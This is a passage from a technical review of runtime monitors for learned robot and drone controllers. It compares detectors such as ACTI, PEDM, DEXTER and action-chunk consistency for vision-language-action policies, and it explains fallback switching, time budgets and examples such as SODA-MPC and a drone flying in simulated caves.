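Averaging raised the AUROC from 0.929 to 0.969 but also increased the delay from 2.2 to 6.2 steps. Including the action added only about 0.01 to the AUROC in the full study. Mittag and colleagues point out that their controllers almost always take the same action in the same state, so the state largely determines the action. In a pilot study with one controller and no clean twins, including the action had seemed to add 0.09.

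ACTI might keep little of its lead over PEDM if PEDM had the same averaging and correction for the time step, though Mittag and colleagues did not test this. The mean lead is 0.041, and averaging alone adds 0.040 at medium strength. The lead is largest for the weakest anomalies, where ACTI scores 0.923 and PEDM 0.827, and it shrinks to between 0.01 and 0.02 for the strongest. At medium strength, averaging may well account for the whole lead. PEDM's score is also noisier before averaging, because it depends on random samples, so PEDM could benefit from averaging at least as much as ACTI does.

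The occupancy score is the only separate familiarity signal that the study added to a dynamics check. It measures how far a state-action pair lies from the average pair in normal runs, so it can detect a machine that behaves predictably in an unfamiliar place. With equal weights, the combination of ACTI and the occupancy score did better than ACTI alone on Acrobot (0.966 compared with 0.951) but worse on HalfCheetah (0.976 compared with 0.986). None of the four shared anomalies was designed to produce unfamiliar states with predictable motion, so these results may understate the occupancy score's value. No detector in the study combined ensemble disagreement and the forward residual as separate signals, so the study doesn't show what disagreement would add to the residual.

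### Faults that change the motion

The main results mostly cover sensor anomalies. Three of the four shared anomalies alter the recorded readings after the run, so the controller never reacts to them and the machine moves normally. The fourth, a stuck actuator, changes the motion. The other physical faults passed the strength check in only some of the tasks, and Mittag and colleagues report those combinations of fault and task separately. In the selected AUROC values below, "larger movements" means that every change of state is larger than normal by a constant factor, and "growing movements" means that the factor increases gradually.

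| Task and anomaly | Ensemble disagreement | Plain residual | PEDM | ACTI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LunarLander, larger movements | 0.536 | 0.686 | 0.790 | 0.805 |
| LunarLander, growing movements | 0.526 | 0.633 | 0.729 | 0.724 |
| LunarLander, delayed observations | 0.518 | 0.688 | 0.733 | 0.68 |
| Acrobot, larger movements | 0.587 | 0.868 | 0.948 | 0.96 |
| Acrobot, weaker response to one action | 0.512 | 0.565 | 0.622 | 0.630 |
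| Breakout, growing movements | 0.772 | 0.759 | 0.667 | 0.808 |
| Breakout, delayed observations | 0.487 | 0.493 | 0.540 | 0.680 |
| Breakout, weaker response to one action | 0.519 | 0.610 | 0.600 | 0.894 |

In LunarLander and Acrobot, ensemble disagreement is barely better than chance, as expected when the networks all make the same wrong prediction. PEDM beats the plain residual by 0.08 to 0.10 on larger and growing movements in these two tasks, a much bigger gain than in the main results. This is the study's best evidence that building uncertainty into the residual can help. But part of the gain may come from using several networks instead of one, and in Breakout the plain residual is 0.09 better on growing movements. ACTI's lead over PEDM also nearly disappears for the changed movements in LunarLander and Acrobot, even though only ACTI averages its scores.

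Delayed observations remain difficult for every detector. In LunarLander, ACTI detects them only when its input includes the actions, scoring about 0.68 with them and 0.517 without. PEDM scores highest in LunarLander, and DEXTER with CUSUM scores highest in Breakout, at 0.720. Mittag and colleagues left out delays in the other four tasks because longer delays did not reliably have larger effects.

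Mittag and colleagues built both the benchmark and ACTI, so the ranking warrants some caution. But they fixed the main comparisons in advance and report that their central idea added nothing, which makes bias in ACTI's favour less likely. A bigger limitation for anyone choosing a monitor is that every fault was simulated and began at a known, fixed time.

### Anomalies that are correlated over time

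A sequence can be abnormal even if no single transition in it is. Nasvytis and colleagues give the example of dust on a camera lens, which causes a series of related errors and not independent ones. They simulated this with noise $Y_t$ that depends on its previous value:

$$Y_t=\phi Y_{t-1}+\varepsilon_t .$$

With $\phi=0$ the noise at each step is independent, and with $\phi$ close to 1 it changes slowly. The controllers trained with independent noise, and each test run began with it. At a random time the noise became correlated across steps, but its overall level stayed the same. In another version, each noise value depended on the one two steps earlier.

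One-step prediction does not help much in detecting sensor noise that has become correlated over time. If a drone hovers in place and only its sensor noise varies, a model trained on independent noise predicts the average reading, because in its training data the last error didn't help predict the next. The residual is then the current noise, which is the same size whether or not it is correlated. In the test closest to this example, PEDM's AUROC was about chance, at 0.51 for noise correlated from one step to the next and 0.50 for the two-step version.

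DEXTER, the detector that Nasvytis and colleagues propose, uses a software library to compute hundreds of statistics for each state variable over the latest ten-step window, such as the number of peaks and the correlation between successive values. It then passes them to an isolation forest, a set of random decision trees that repeatedly split the data. An unusual window tends to be separated from the rest after only a few splits, which gives it a high score. The final score is the average over all the state variables.

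DEXTER scored 0.89 and 0.83 in the test where PEDM was at chance. Nasvytis and colleagues also added noise to the observations in CartPole, Acrobot and Reacher, and to the states in CartPole and Reacher. DEXTER had the highest AUROC in 28 of these 30 settings, while PEDM averaged 0.59 for noisy observations and 0.57 for noisy states. With a CUSUM rule set to a false-alert rate of 1% of episodes, DEXTER detected the correlated observation noise in CartPole within 13 to 23 steps on average, while PEDM with the same kind of rule took 79 to 199 steps. Reacher was harder, and DEXTER's AUROC for two-step observation noise there was only 0.60 to 0.63.

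On the disturbances that Haider and colleagues had used to test PEDM, the better detector depended on severity. PEDM scored at least 0.90 on nine of the ten severe disturbances, while DEXTER scored 0.55 to 0.73. DEXTER usually did better on the minor disturbances, scoring 0.71 to 0.76.

DEXTER's detection scores for minor disturbances are suspicious. They are nearly the same for five kinds of disturbance across CartPole and Reacher, and in CartPole they are all higher than its detection scores for the severe versions. An anomaly score that rises during normal runs could produce this pattern, because Nasvytis and colleagues compared steps from before and after the disturbance began in the same episode. Mittag and colleagues found no such rise in DEXTER's anomaly score, but their six tasks did not include CartPole or Reacher.

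Nasvytis and colleagues suggest using DEXTER and PEDM together, one for slow changes and the other for abrupt ones. The results make this plausible, because each detector is strong where the other is weak, but they did not test a combination. Running both would also add to DEXTER's already long computing time. DEXTER takes 18 milliseconds per transition, which is most of the 20 milliseconds available on a machine that runs at 50 steps per second, and in Breakout it took 117 milliseconds.

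In the preprint *DEEDEE*, Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues (2025) replace DEXTER's 794 statistics per variable with two, the average over the window and a measure of how similar the latest reading is to the earlier ones. They report about 600 times less computation than DEXTER and an average accuracy about five percentage points higher than strong existing detectors. If that saving held on the hardware Mittag and colleagues used, checking each transition would take about 30 microseconds. The detector still reads only states, so it could miss a fault that shows up only as a mismatch between command and motion.

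### A shorter record on a real robot

Simulated faults usually give a detector more evidence than a real failure would. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026), a preprint, describes a failure monitor with a median AUROC of 0.86 to 1.00 in simulation but only 0.70 and 0.60 on two tasks with a physical robot. The small size of the robot sample (11 failures in one task and 14 in the other) does not seem to explain the difference, because the simulation scores came from equally small samples and training the robot monitor on more attempts did not improve its AUROC.

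The preprint attributes the gap to how much of each failure the recording contained. In simulation, a failed attempt continued to the step limit, and about 65% of its frames came after the failure began. On the robot, an operator stopped the attempt early, so only 9% to 14% of the frames, or about two seconds, came after the failure began. The faults in the fifteen-detector comparison lasted two thirds of each run, so its AUROC values mostly reflect scores from well after a fault began, when a real machine might already have stopped or crashed.

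## Monitoring robot policies that output sequences of actions

The controllers in most of the experiments so far choose one action at a time. Many recent policies for robot arms instead output a sequence of future actions, called an action chunk. The robot executes the first part of the chunk, and then the policy takes new camera images and plans again. For example, the policy $\pi_{0.5}$ typically plans 20 actions and replans after 10.

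A diffusion policy starts from random numbers and refines them into a chunk of actions over several steps. A vision-language-action (VLA) model, such as $\pi_{0.5}$, takes camera images, the arm's position and an instruction in words, and often generates the chunk with flow matching, a technique closely related to diffusion.

Policies that output sequences of actions, or chunks, usually come without a dynamics model, and predicting the next camera image accurately enough to compute a useful residual takes a lot of computation. Sampling several chunks from the same observation shows how much the policy's outputs vary, but much of that variation can be harmless. For example, if the instruction is to stack any cup into a larger one, the samples may differ only in which cup the robot picks up. Monitors for these policies therefore use other evidence, such as whether successive chunks agree and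 whether the policy's internal features resemble those from its training data.

### Comparing overlapping plans

If a chunk has $H$ actions and the robot executes $R$ of them before replanning, the remaining $H-R$ actions cover the same time steps as the start of the next chunk. These overlapping predictions usually agree when the task is going well, but a failing policy often changes its plan each time it replans.

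STAC, a detector that Agia (2026) presents in his dissertation, *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, measures the statistical distance between the overlapping parts of two successive action distributions. The policy samples many chunks at each planning step, so the monitor can compare whole sets of plans. One possible distance is the maximum mean discrepancy. If $x_1,\dots,x_n$ are the overlapping parts of the earlier samples and $y_1,\dots,y_n$ those of the new ones, its square is

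$$D^2=\frac1{n^2}\sum_{i,j}k(x_i,x_j)+\frac1{n^2}\sum_{i,j}k(y_i,y_j)-\frac2{n^2}\sum_{i,j}k(x_i,y_j),$$

where $k(x,y)=e^{-\lVert x-y\rVert^2/2\ell^2}$ measures similarity and $\ell$ is a length scale.

Suppose a gripper has to pass a bottle with 5 cm to spare on either side. Two of the four earlier samples go left and two go right, and $\ell$ is 2 cm. If the new samples split the same way, $D^2$ is 0, although comparing one old sample with one new sample could have shown a 10 cm mismatch. If all the new samples go straight at the bottle, $D^2$ is 1.41. If they all go right, it is 0.5. That last change may be normal, because once the arm has begun to move right, going left no longer makes sense.

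Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-FAIL*, propose a cheaper check called action chunk consistency (ACC). It compares the chunk that the robot was executing with the one that replaces it, so it needs only one sample per planning step. Let $a^t_{i,d}$ be the position planned for the gripper at step $i$ of chunk $t$ along axis $d$. The score for $D$ axes is

$$\hat S_t=\frac1D\sum_{d=1}^{D}\frac{1}{v_d^t}\left[\frac1{H-R}\sum_{i=1}^{H-R}\left|a^{t-1}_{R+i,d}-a^t_{i,d}\right|\right].$$

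The divisor $v_d^t$ represents the robot's speed. It is the range of positions in the overlapping part of the new chunk, with a minimum value to keep the score from becoming huge when the arm is nearly still. Dividing by it gives a mismatch more weight during slow, precise movements, as in this example with one axis and three overlapping steps.

| | Earlier chunk (cm) | New chunk (cm) | Average mismatch (cm) | Range (cm) | Score |
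|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast reach | 10, 12, 14 | 11, 13, 15 | 1 | 4 | 0.25 |
| Slow approach | 10, 10.5, 11 | 11, 11.5, 12 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |

In long simulated tasks with X-VLA, a smaller VLA, this division raised the area under the precision-recall curve from 0.75 to 0.96. (A perfect detector has an area of 1, and random scores give an area equal to the share of runs that failed.) The division made much less difference on real robot arms, and in one task it lowered the area from 0.90 to 0.83.

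A single change of plan can be harmless, so ACC takes an exponentially weighted average of its scores, with a weight of 0.1 on the newest. After five replans, the average reflects 41% of a lasting rise in $\hat S_t$. That takes 50 actions if the robot executes ten each time. ACC also has nothing to compare if the robot finishes every chunk before replanning.

### Distance in the policy's features

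ACC misses a policy that keeps making the same plan in a situation it doesn't recognise. Seligmann and colleagues therefore pair it with a measure of unfamiliarity. Just before its output layer, the policy has a list of 1,024 features for each planned action. After training, they run the policy once over its training data and compute the mean $\mu_s$ and covariance $\Sigma_s$ of the features at each position $s$ in the chunk. During operation, the score for features $f_s$ is

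$$\max_s\;(f_s-\mu_s)^{\mathsf T}\,\Sigma_s^{-1}(f_s-\mu_s).$$

This has the same form as the innovation test, but it measures distance from the training data rather than prediction error. The features also depend on the random numbers the policy starts from, so Seligmann and colleagues always use the same numbers for the monitor. With another feature-based detector on $\pi_{0.5}$, random starting values reduced the area under the precision-recall curve from 0.73 to 0.49.

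The combined monitor alerts if either score passes its threshold. It added 3 milliseconds to X-VLA's 136-millisecond planning step and 1 millisecond to $\pi_{0.5}$'s 77-millisecond step. In one task, the pass over the training data took about an hour.

### Results on real robot arms

Seligmann and colleagues tested the monitor with $\pi_{0.5}$ and X-VLA on six tasks using a real arm: stacking blocks, stacking T-shaped objects, stacking cups, putting red cubes in a drawer, moving a toy carrot between pans, and loading a toy mixer. Some runs began with unfamiliar layouts or objects, but the task was always possible. The researchers set each threshold from 20 successful runs, aiming for false alerts in 5% of runs.

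Seligmann and colleagues compared the monitor with three methods, STAC, ACE and Diff, which each used 32 samples. ACE measures how widely the sampled chunks vary, and Diff applies the policy's training loss to the policy's own output. These methods were too slow to run live, so they were run on recordings. The table gives unweighted averages over eleven pairings of policy and task. It omits $\pi_{0.5}$ on the cups task because the paper's detailed results for that pairing repeat X-VLA's figures.

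| Detector | Failed runs detected | Successful runs with a false alert |
|---|---|---|
| ACC | 67% | 7% |
| Feature distance | 51% | 5% |
| Either of these two | 79% | 10% |
| ACE | 63% | 7% |
| Diff | 57% | 6% |
| STAC | 30% | 5% |

Detection rates varied widely around these averages. The feature distance detected 96% of X-VLA's failures on the drawer task but only 1% of $\pi_{0.5}$'s failures on the carrot task, where ACC detected 89%. ACC did well when the arm made jerky movements, and the feature distance tended to do better when the policy repeated the same failed attempt or fell back on a standard movement. On the mixer task with $\pi_{0.5}$, the pair detected only 33% of failures, while ACE detected 77%.

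The false-alert rates are rough. X-VLA rarely stacked the T-shaped objects successfully, and setting the threshold used 20 of its successful runs, so only about two were left for measuring false alerts.

STAC's low average may also be due more to this particular test than to the method. With X-VLA, it gave no useful signal on five of the six real tasks, yet its area under the precision-recall curve was 0.98 on the cup task and at least 0.99 in simulation. This contrast suggests that its settings did not suit some of the tasks.

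To measure how early the alerts came, Seligmann and colleagues recorded the detection time as a share of the run, counting a missed failure as 100%. They combined the results for different thresholds into one area. Dividing this area by the policy's success rate gives an average share, which for $\pi_{0.5}$ stacking the T-shaped objects is about 31% for the pair, 38% for ACC and 53% for STAC. These figures show how far into the run the alert came, not how long before the failure. Seligmann and colleagues did not mark when each failure began, partly because the policies could retry a failed step.

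ACC and the feature distance together detected more failures than ACC alone, but they also gave more false alerts. The precision-recall area, which does not depend on a chosen threshold, averaged 0.89 for ACC, 0.86 for the pair and 0.82 for the feature distance over all twelve pairings. The pair beat the better of its two components in three pairings, tied with it in two and did worse in seven. In simulation, ACC alone also scored 0.02 to 0.03 higher than the pair on average. The pair's score weights the two signals equally, so the weaker one can push successful runs up the ranking, much as the extra channels did in Or's PushT study. The pair's main advantage is earlier detection, since it beat ACC on the time measure in eight of the twelve pairings. Seligmann and colleagues chose ACC's settings on the cups and on one set of simulated tasks, so the results for those may be slightly optimistic.

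### Matching the false-alert rates

A combined monitor can appear better simply because the comparison uses different false-alert rates. The preprint *Reasoning as a Double-Edged Sword* (Trinh, Akhtar and Azam, 2026) gives an example with a simulated VLA that writes a short plan in words before it acts. One monitor checked whether the plan matched the instruction. A combined monitor gave equal weight to this check and to a measure of how unusual the action was. A run counted as a success only if the robot completed the task and the monitor never alerted.

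With disturbed inputs, the plan check alone had a success rate of 48.8%, compared with 42.2% for the fused monitor, after Trinh and colleagues calibrated both to a target of alerts on 8% of normal runs. Before calibration, the fused monitor seemed to raise the success rate by 24.6 percentage points over the plan check, but the plan check had a poorly chosen threshold that caused alerts on 40% to 67% of normal runs.

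Even this comparison was not fully matched, because the false-alert rates on new normal runs were 3.7% for the plan check and 8.5% for the fused monitor. The success measure also penalises every alert on a run that would have succeeded. It gives no credit for stopping a run that would have failed, so no monitor could score above the 49.8% that the policy achieved without one. The experiment shows that the apparent gain came from the bad threshold, but it does not show whether the fused monitor would be useful where stopping a failing robot prevents damage.

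The same caution applies to the 79% and 67% in the VLA-FAIL results. Each component had its own 5% target, so the pair's combined limit was 10%. Splitting a 5% limit equally between them would take at least 39 calibration runs, but Seligmann and colleagues had 20. With 20 runs, a 5% threshold is already the highest calibration score, so one unusual successful run can raise it enough to make the monitor miss many failures.

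### Fitting an uncertainty estimate after training

An ensemble is an especially expensive way to estimate epistemic uncertainty when each member is a VLA. Keller, Bloße and colleagues (2026), in the preprint *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies*, obtain an estimate from a single trained policy without changing it. They run the policy over observations from its training demonstrations, store the resulting features, and apply the variance formula of a Gaussian process. If $z$ is the feature vector of a new observation and $Z$ is the stored set, the uncertainty is

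$$u(z)=1-k(z,Z)\,(K+\lambda I)^{-1}\,k(Z,z),$$

where $K$ contains the similarities between all pairs of stored vectors and $\lambda$ is a small constant. As usual for a Gaussian process, the score grows with distance from the data, here from about 0 to 1. The formula contains no actions or outcomes, so there is nothing to train by gradient descent. The fitting consists of rescaling the features, choosing the length scale of $k$ and factorising one matrix.

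Suppose $z$ has a similarity of 0.5 to one stored observation. If we ignore $\lambda$, its uncertainty is $1-0.5^2=0.75$. Adding an exact copy of that observation leaves the uncertainty at about 0.75 because the copy adds no new information. If the second observation instead has a similarity of 0.5 to both $z$ and the first observation, the uncertainty drops to 0.67. By contrast, the feature distance in VLA-FAIL summarises all the training data with one mean and covariance per position, so it can miss a gap between two groups of demonstrations.

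Keller and colleagues tested two versions on SmolVLA, a small vision-language-action model, in simulated household tasks. The context version uses features from the part of the policy that processes images and language. The decoder version uses features from the part that generates actions, which it does by refining them from a random starting point. The features are taken near the end of this refinement, with the same random starting point each time. The main baseline was the disagreement between two separately trained policies.

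| Test | Context version | Decoder version | Two policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation between a task's uncertainty and its failure rate | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| AUROC for failures within a task, ordinary starts | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| AUROC for disturbed starting observations | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| AUROC for disturbances during a run | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.76 |
| Minutes to score 500 starting situations | 0.8 | 8.9 | 38.8 |

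The single-policy estimates perform as well as the two-policy ensemble or slightly better, with much less computation and no second policy to train. Over 15 rounds of adding demonstrations and retraining, the context version needed about 15 minutes of extra GPU time, compared with about 15 hours for the ensemble.

Simply counting the demonstrations for each task gave a correlation of 0.82, so the test behind the high correlation in the first row mostly measures whether a method can tell which tasks the training covered. Predicting which runs of the same task will fail was much harder. After ten rounds of added demonstrations, about 44% of the variation in outcomes came from differences between repeated runs from the same starting situation, which no score computed at the start could predict.

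The results for disturbances are more relevant to a monitor. They cover changes to instructions, cameras, objects and the arm. The tests that introduce a disturbance during a run compare the next 50 steps with the same steps of an undisturbed run. In these tests, both versions detected heavy image noise almost perfectly (AUROC 0.99 to 1.00) but were near chance when the camera moved by 2 cm and 3 degrees (0.54 to 0.55). The results do not include a false-alert rate or a detection delay.

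Keller and colleagues also fitted separate estimates to single inputs, which can help locate a problem. When the arm reported its starting position with an error of 3 cm, the estimate for the arm's state detected every case, with an AUROC of 1.00. The decoder version scored 0.62, and the context version was at chance. When the policy received a familiar instruction from another task, naming objects that were not in the scene, all the single-input estimates were at chance because each input was normal by itself. The context version scored 0.93 on this test, and the decoder version scored 1.00.

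Unfamiliar inputs were not always harmful. Mild image noise raised the estimate for the wrist camera without reducing the success rate. Among the changes that the decoder version detected almost perfectly, some lowered the success rate by less than 20 percentage points, while others made the policy fail every time. The estimate depends on the policy's features, so feature collapse could hide an unfamiliar situation. All the experiments used one policy design in simulation, with three training runs.

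### Plans that are consistently wrong

Seligmann and colleagues found that their monitor can miss failures such as ignoring an instruction or confidently stopping before the task is complete. For example, a robot told to put the yellow cup in a mixer may reach smoothly for the purple one. Because successive action chunks agree and the scene is familiar, ACC and the feature distance may not rise.

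Sentinel, which Agia presents in the same dissertation as STAC, runs STAC alongside a vision-language model that answers questions about video of the run to assess whether the robot is making progress on its task. Agia divides failures into erratic failures, which STAC should detect, and task-progression failures, which the vision-language model should detect. He tested Sentinel on diffusion policies that pushed a block, covered an object and closed a box in simulation, and on a real robot that tucked in a chair.

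STAC misses an arm that steadily pushes a box lid in the wrong direction, because the arm's plans remain consistent. The vision-language model can detect from the video that the lid isn't closing, but it is slow and needs enough video to judge progress. It can also miss a failure that the camera doesn't show, such as a lid that looks closed but hasn't latched. Using STAC for erratic motion and the vision-language model for lack of progress makes sense because erratic motion usually needs a faster response. An arm that starts to jerk beside a glass could knock it over before the video shows that the task is going wrong.

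*Successive chunks can also agree when the robot cannot carry them out.* Suppose two chunks both place the gripper at 10, 16 and 22 cm at intervals of a tenth of a second. The mismatch is zero, but the plan requires a speed of 60 cm per second and the arm is limited to 40. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in the survey *Physical AI*, add that a suitable target can become outdated while the policy is still computing, because the robot and its surroundings keep moving. A monitor can check planned positions against speed and joint limits without a dynamics model. It needs a prediction of the motion, as in Or's study, to tell whether a feasible command will have the intended effect.

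Seligmann and colleagues compared their monitor with RAPT, a learned dynamics check, on four of the real tasks. RAPT predicts the arm's position and gripper state from its past states and actions. In the carrot task with X-VLA, RAPT's area under the precision-recall curve was 0.52, compared with 1.00 for the monitor. This may be because RAPT received no information about the carrot or the pans, and an arm can move exactly as predicted after dropping what it was carrying. But in the drawer task, RAPT was slightly better with both policies (0.93 against 0.91 with X-VLA, and 0.72 against 0.68 with $\pi_{0.5}$). Seligmann and colleagues did not test the monitor and RAPT together, so it is unknown whether a dynamics check would catch failures that the policy's own plans and features do not reveal.

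## What the control system does after an alert

An alert only prevents harm if the control system responds suitably and in time. The mildest response is to log the alert and carry on, which helps engineers find gaps in the training data but does not make the current run safer. Warning a human operator may make it safer, if the operator can work out what is wrong quickly enough. Slowing down disrupts the task little and leaves more time for every later response. The system can also correct individual actions, hand over to a fallback controller or stop the machine. Stopping is usually simple for a robot arm, but a drone falls if its rotors stop, and a car that stops on a motorway creates a new danger.

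A less disruptive response can have a lower threshold, so one score can have several thresholds that trigger different responses. For example, a drone might log the score when it reaches a level that 20% of normal flights reach, slow down at a level that 5% reach, and land at a level that 0.5% reach.

### Correcting the action

A filter leaves the learned controller in charge and changes only the actions that seem dangerous. Gronauer, Haider and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning with Ensemble Model Predictive Safety Certification*, designed one to protect a system while its controller is still learning. At each step, it receives the proposed action $a_t$ and searches for a plan of $N$ actions $v_0,\dots,v_{N-1}$ that minimises

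$$\lVert a_t - v_0\rVert^2 .$$

An ensemble of dynamics models checks the plan. Each model predicts a region of possible states for every step. The plan passes only if all these regions lie within the safety limits and the final ones lie in a set of states where a simple backup controller can keep the system safe. The system then executes $v_0$, which equals the proposed action $a_t$ if that action was already acceptable.

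Suppose a drone's policy commands a climb at 3 m/s under a ceiling. Four models predict that the drone can level off in time, and the fifth predicts a collision. The filter looks for the climb speed closest to 3 m/s at which all five models predict no collision, which might be 2 m/s. If it finds no acceptable plan, it continues with the last plan that passed.

This filter combines uncertainty with a dynamics check before the controller acts, because fewer plans are acceptable when the models disagree. It led to far fewer safety violations than comparable learning methods, and to none when Gronauer and colleagues added a rough model of the system. However, it assumes that the ensemble's predictions capture the system's true path, which Gronauer and colleagues call a very strong assumption because a learned model can be accurate only where it has data. Like the latent safety filter, this filter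 computes no residual, so it can't account for a rotor that cracks in flight.

### The Simplex architecture and runtime assurance

The standard design for switching between controllers has an untrusted controller that performs well, a trusted one that may perform worse, and a monitor that chooses between them. In *ASTM F3269*, Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues trace this design to the Simplex architecture, which Seto and colleagues proposed in 1998 and Sha applied to aerospace in 2001. Engineers now call the general approach runtime assurance, and it lets them use a controller that they cannot fully verify in advance.

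*Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), from the international standards organisation ASTM, describes such a system for drones and other aircraft. In its terms, the learned controller is a "complex function" and the fallback is a "recovery function". A safety monitor watches the controller's output, the aircraft's behaviour or both. When either passes a trigger threshold, the monitor triggers a switch to the recovery function. The threshold is set inside the predefined bounds, which the aircraft must never cross, so that the recovery function can act before the aircraft reaches them.

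The fallback must take over while the drone is still in $R$, the set of states from which the fallback can keep it safe. The monitor therefore has to alert early enough that the drone cannot leave $R$ between the alert and the takeover. $R$ depends on velocity as well as position, so a drone hovering a metre from a wall may be in $R$ even though one flying towards the wall at 15 m/s from the same place is not.

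An unfamiliar state is not necessarily dangerous, so an OOD score does not measure how close the machine is to the edge of $R$. A system that relies on a fallback must therefore check that distance separately and treat the OOD score as an additional reason to switch to the fallback.

### The time budget

For a response to work,

$$t_{\text{detect}} + t_{\text{switch}} + t_{\text{recover}} < t_{\text{hazard}},$$

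where $t_{\text{hazard}}$ is the time from the start of the anomaly until harm occurs. The best detectors in the fifteen-detector comparison took 11 or 12 steps on average. At 50 steps per second, 11 steps take 0.22 seconds, in which a drone flying at 15 m/s travels 3.3 metres.

When the recovery is braking, distances are easier to work with, because the drone slows as it approaches the obstacle. Suppose handing over control and tilting backwards take 0.3 seconds, and the drone then brakes at 5.7 m/s², the limit for a 30-degree tilt.

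| | At 15 m/s | At 7.5 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Detection (0.22 s) | 3.3 m | 1.7 m |
| Switching (0.3 s) | 4.5 m | 2.3 m |
| Braking to a stop | 19.7 m | 4.9 m |
| Total | 27.5 m | 8.8 m |

Slowing down is a good first response to a doubtful score because halving the speed cuts the total stopping distance by about two thirds.

The average delay understates the distance needed when a fault is slow to detect. If detection takes 50 steps, the drone travels 15 metres before the alert and needs 39 metres in all. The 11-step figure also came from a threshold that about 5% of normal steps exceed, which means about 2.5 false alerts per second at this control rate. No fallback could take over that often, so a realistic threshold would be higher and the delay longer.

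### Returning control

After a false alert or a passing gust, the system should usually return control to the learned controller. If it does this as soon as the score drops below the alert threshold, a score that hovers around the threshold can make control pass back and forth many times a second, which engineers call chattering. Each handover can jolt the machine, and neither controller may keep control long enough to complete a manoeuvre. Nagarajan and colleagues list chattering among the problems designers must solve if they allow control to return.

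One way to prevent repeated switching between the learned controller and the fallback is to set a lower threshold for returning. With an alert threshold of 1.0 and a return threshold of 0.7, scores that vary between 0.9 and 1.1 cause one switch to the fallback and no return. Another way is to require a minimum dwell time, for example by returning only after the score has stayed below 0.7 for 100 steps, which is two seconds at 50 Hz.

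Neither rule helps if the fallback hides the problem. A drone with ice on its rotors may produce low scores while the fallback makes it hover gently. The monitor then returns control to the policy, which starts a fast climb, and the scores rise again. The system could limit the number of returns per flight, or keep the fallback active until an inspection finds the cause.

### SODA-MPC: disagreement about a pedestrian

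*Safe, Out-of-Distribution-Adaptive MPC with Conformalized Neural Network Ensembles* (Contreras, Shorinwa and Schwager, 2024) describes a simulated car that changes how it plans when a pedestrian behaves unusually. The system, SODA-MPC, uses model predictive control, which plans a sequence of actions with a model, executes the first few and then plans again. The learned component predicts the pedestrian's path with ten small networks, each of which predicts the next position from the last 14. In normal operation, the car plans around their average prediction.

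The score is the largest singular value of the covariance matrix of the ten predictions, which is the variance in the direction where the predictions differ most. For the matrix used earlier, with variances of 4 and a covariance of 3, the score is 7, because the predictions vary most along the diagonal.

Contreras and colleagues object that the usual measures of ensemble disagreement are not tied to any probability, so the same variance might be routine for one ensemble and extraordinary for another. To set a threshold, they took one random point from each of 100 recorded pedestrian paths and used the 97th smallest score, which was 0.012. The expected false-alert rate is 4/101, or just under 4% of evaluations. Like any threshold set from normal data, this one is tied to a probability only for false alerts.

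The threshold could be too low for new pedestrians because the networks had trained on inputs almost identical to the calibration points. The rest of each path went into the training data, and neighbouring inputs share 13 of their 14 positions. In ten test runs with new paths, though, the monitor raised false alerts in 12 of 270 evaluations (4.4%), close to the target.

After an alert, the car stops using the networks and avoids every point that the pedestrian could reach at 4.5 m/s, about running speed. After two seconds, these points form a circle with a radius of 9 metres, which can cover the full width of the simulated 7.2-metre road.

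Contreras and colleagues ran ten simulations with normal pedestrians and ten in which the pedestrian suddenly ran straight at the car. SODA-MPC never hit the pedestrian, and it got past in 60% of the normal runs. A version that always used the networks got past in 70%, one run more, but it failed to avoid collisions when the pedestrian ran at the car. A version that always used the reachable region never collided, but it consistently failed to reach its goal. Switching therefore kept most of the networks' performance without their collisions, although ten runs of each kind are too few to establish a low collision rate.

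The monitor flagged 210 of the 230 evaluations made during the attacks. All 20 misses came in the first two evaluations after the pedestrian changed course. The car replanned about every 0.2 seconds, so detection probably took about half a second. At the car's initial speed of 10 m/s, the gap to an oncoming runner shrinks by about seven metres in that time.

SODA-MPC does not compare its predictions with the pedestrian's actual next position. This residual might have detected a sudden run faster, because the one-step prediction error grows almost at once when a pedestrian starts running, while the networks' input still consists mostly of ordinary walking.

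Contreras and colleagues also tried the calibration on Trajectron++, a larger model that predicts the paths of road users. With a target false-alert rate of about 4% per prediction, the monitor raised at least one false alert on 13.9% of 6,230 normal paths and detected 91.7% of 230 altered ones. The score was the width of one model's predicted distributions, which includes ordinary variability. The recorded car did not react to the pedestrians, so the test covers only detection.

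### A drone in simulated caves

Other systems switch controllers when the machine's surroundings are unfamiliar. Ward, Paral and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Resilience of Quadrotors in Underground Environments*, simulated a drone that had to fly to a goal at least 25 metres away. Its learned controller draws 1,024 action sequences from a normalizing flow trained to propose good ones, simulates each, and combines them, giving more weight to the better ones. The slower safety controller plans a path through overlapping spheres of free space and follows it.

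The monitor uses another normalizing flow to estimate how common the drone's surroundings are in the training data. If the surroundings are too rare, the safety controller takes over. Ward and colleagues trained the learned controller in one simple space and tested it there and in another with pillars. They repeated this with two caves built from scans of real underground sites. Each entry gives the success rate over 100 flights, followed by the average time to reach the goal.

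| Controller | Block (familiar) | Pillars (new) | Tunnels (familiar) | Chamber (new) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned | 100%, 36 s | 71%, 28 s | 88%, 43 s | 76%, 38 s |
| Safety | 100%, 40 s | 94%, 60 s | 93%, 145 s | 86%, 133 s |
| Combined | 99%, 39 s | 92%, 51 s | 92%, 46 s | 84%, 51 s |
| Sampling without learning | 98%, 35 s | 93%, 37 s | 90%, 46 s | 78%, 41 s |

In the chamber, the combined controller nearly matched the safety controller's success rate and took less than half the time. It trailed the safety controller by one or two flights in every space, which could be chance. Ward and colleagues suggest that the monitor may have misclassified some situations, or that the safety controller may fail more often when it takes over in mid-flight, often near an obstacle or in a difficult state. In the second case, the drone had already left $R$ or was about to leave it when the switch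 came.

The combined controller looks less impressive next to the one in the last row of the table, a similar sampling controller that draws its actions from an ordinary Gaussian distribution instead of a learned one. In the pillars, the Gaussian controller succeeded about as often and was 14 seconds faster, without any monitor or switch. The combined controller had a clearly higher success rate only in the chamber.

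### A particle accelerator with a moving magnet

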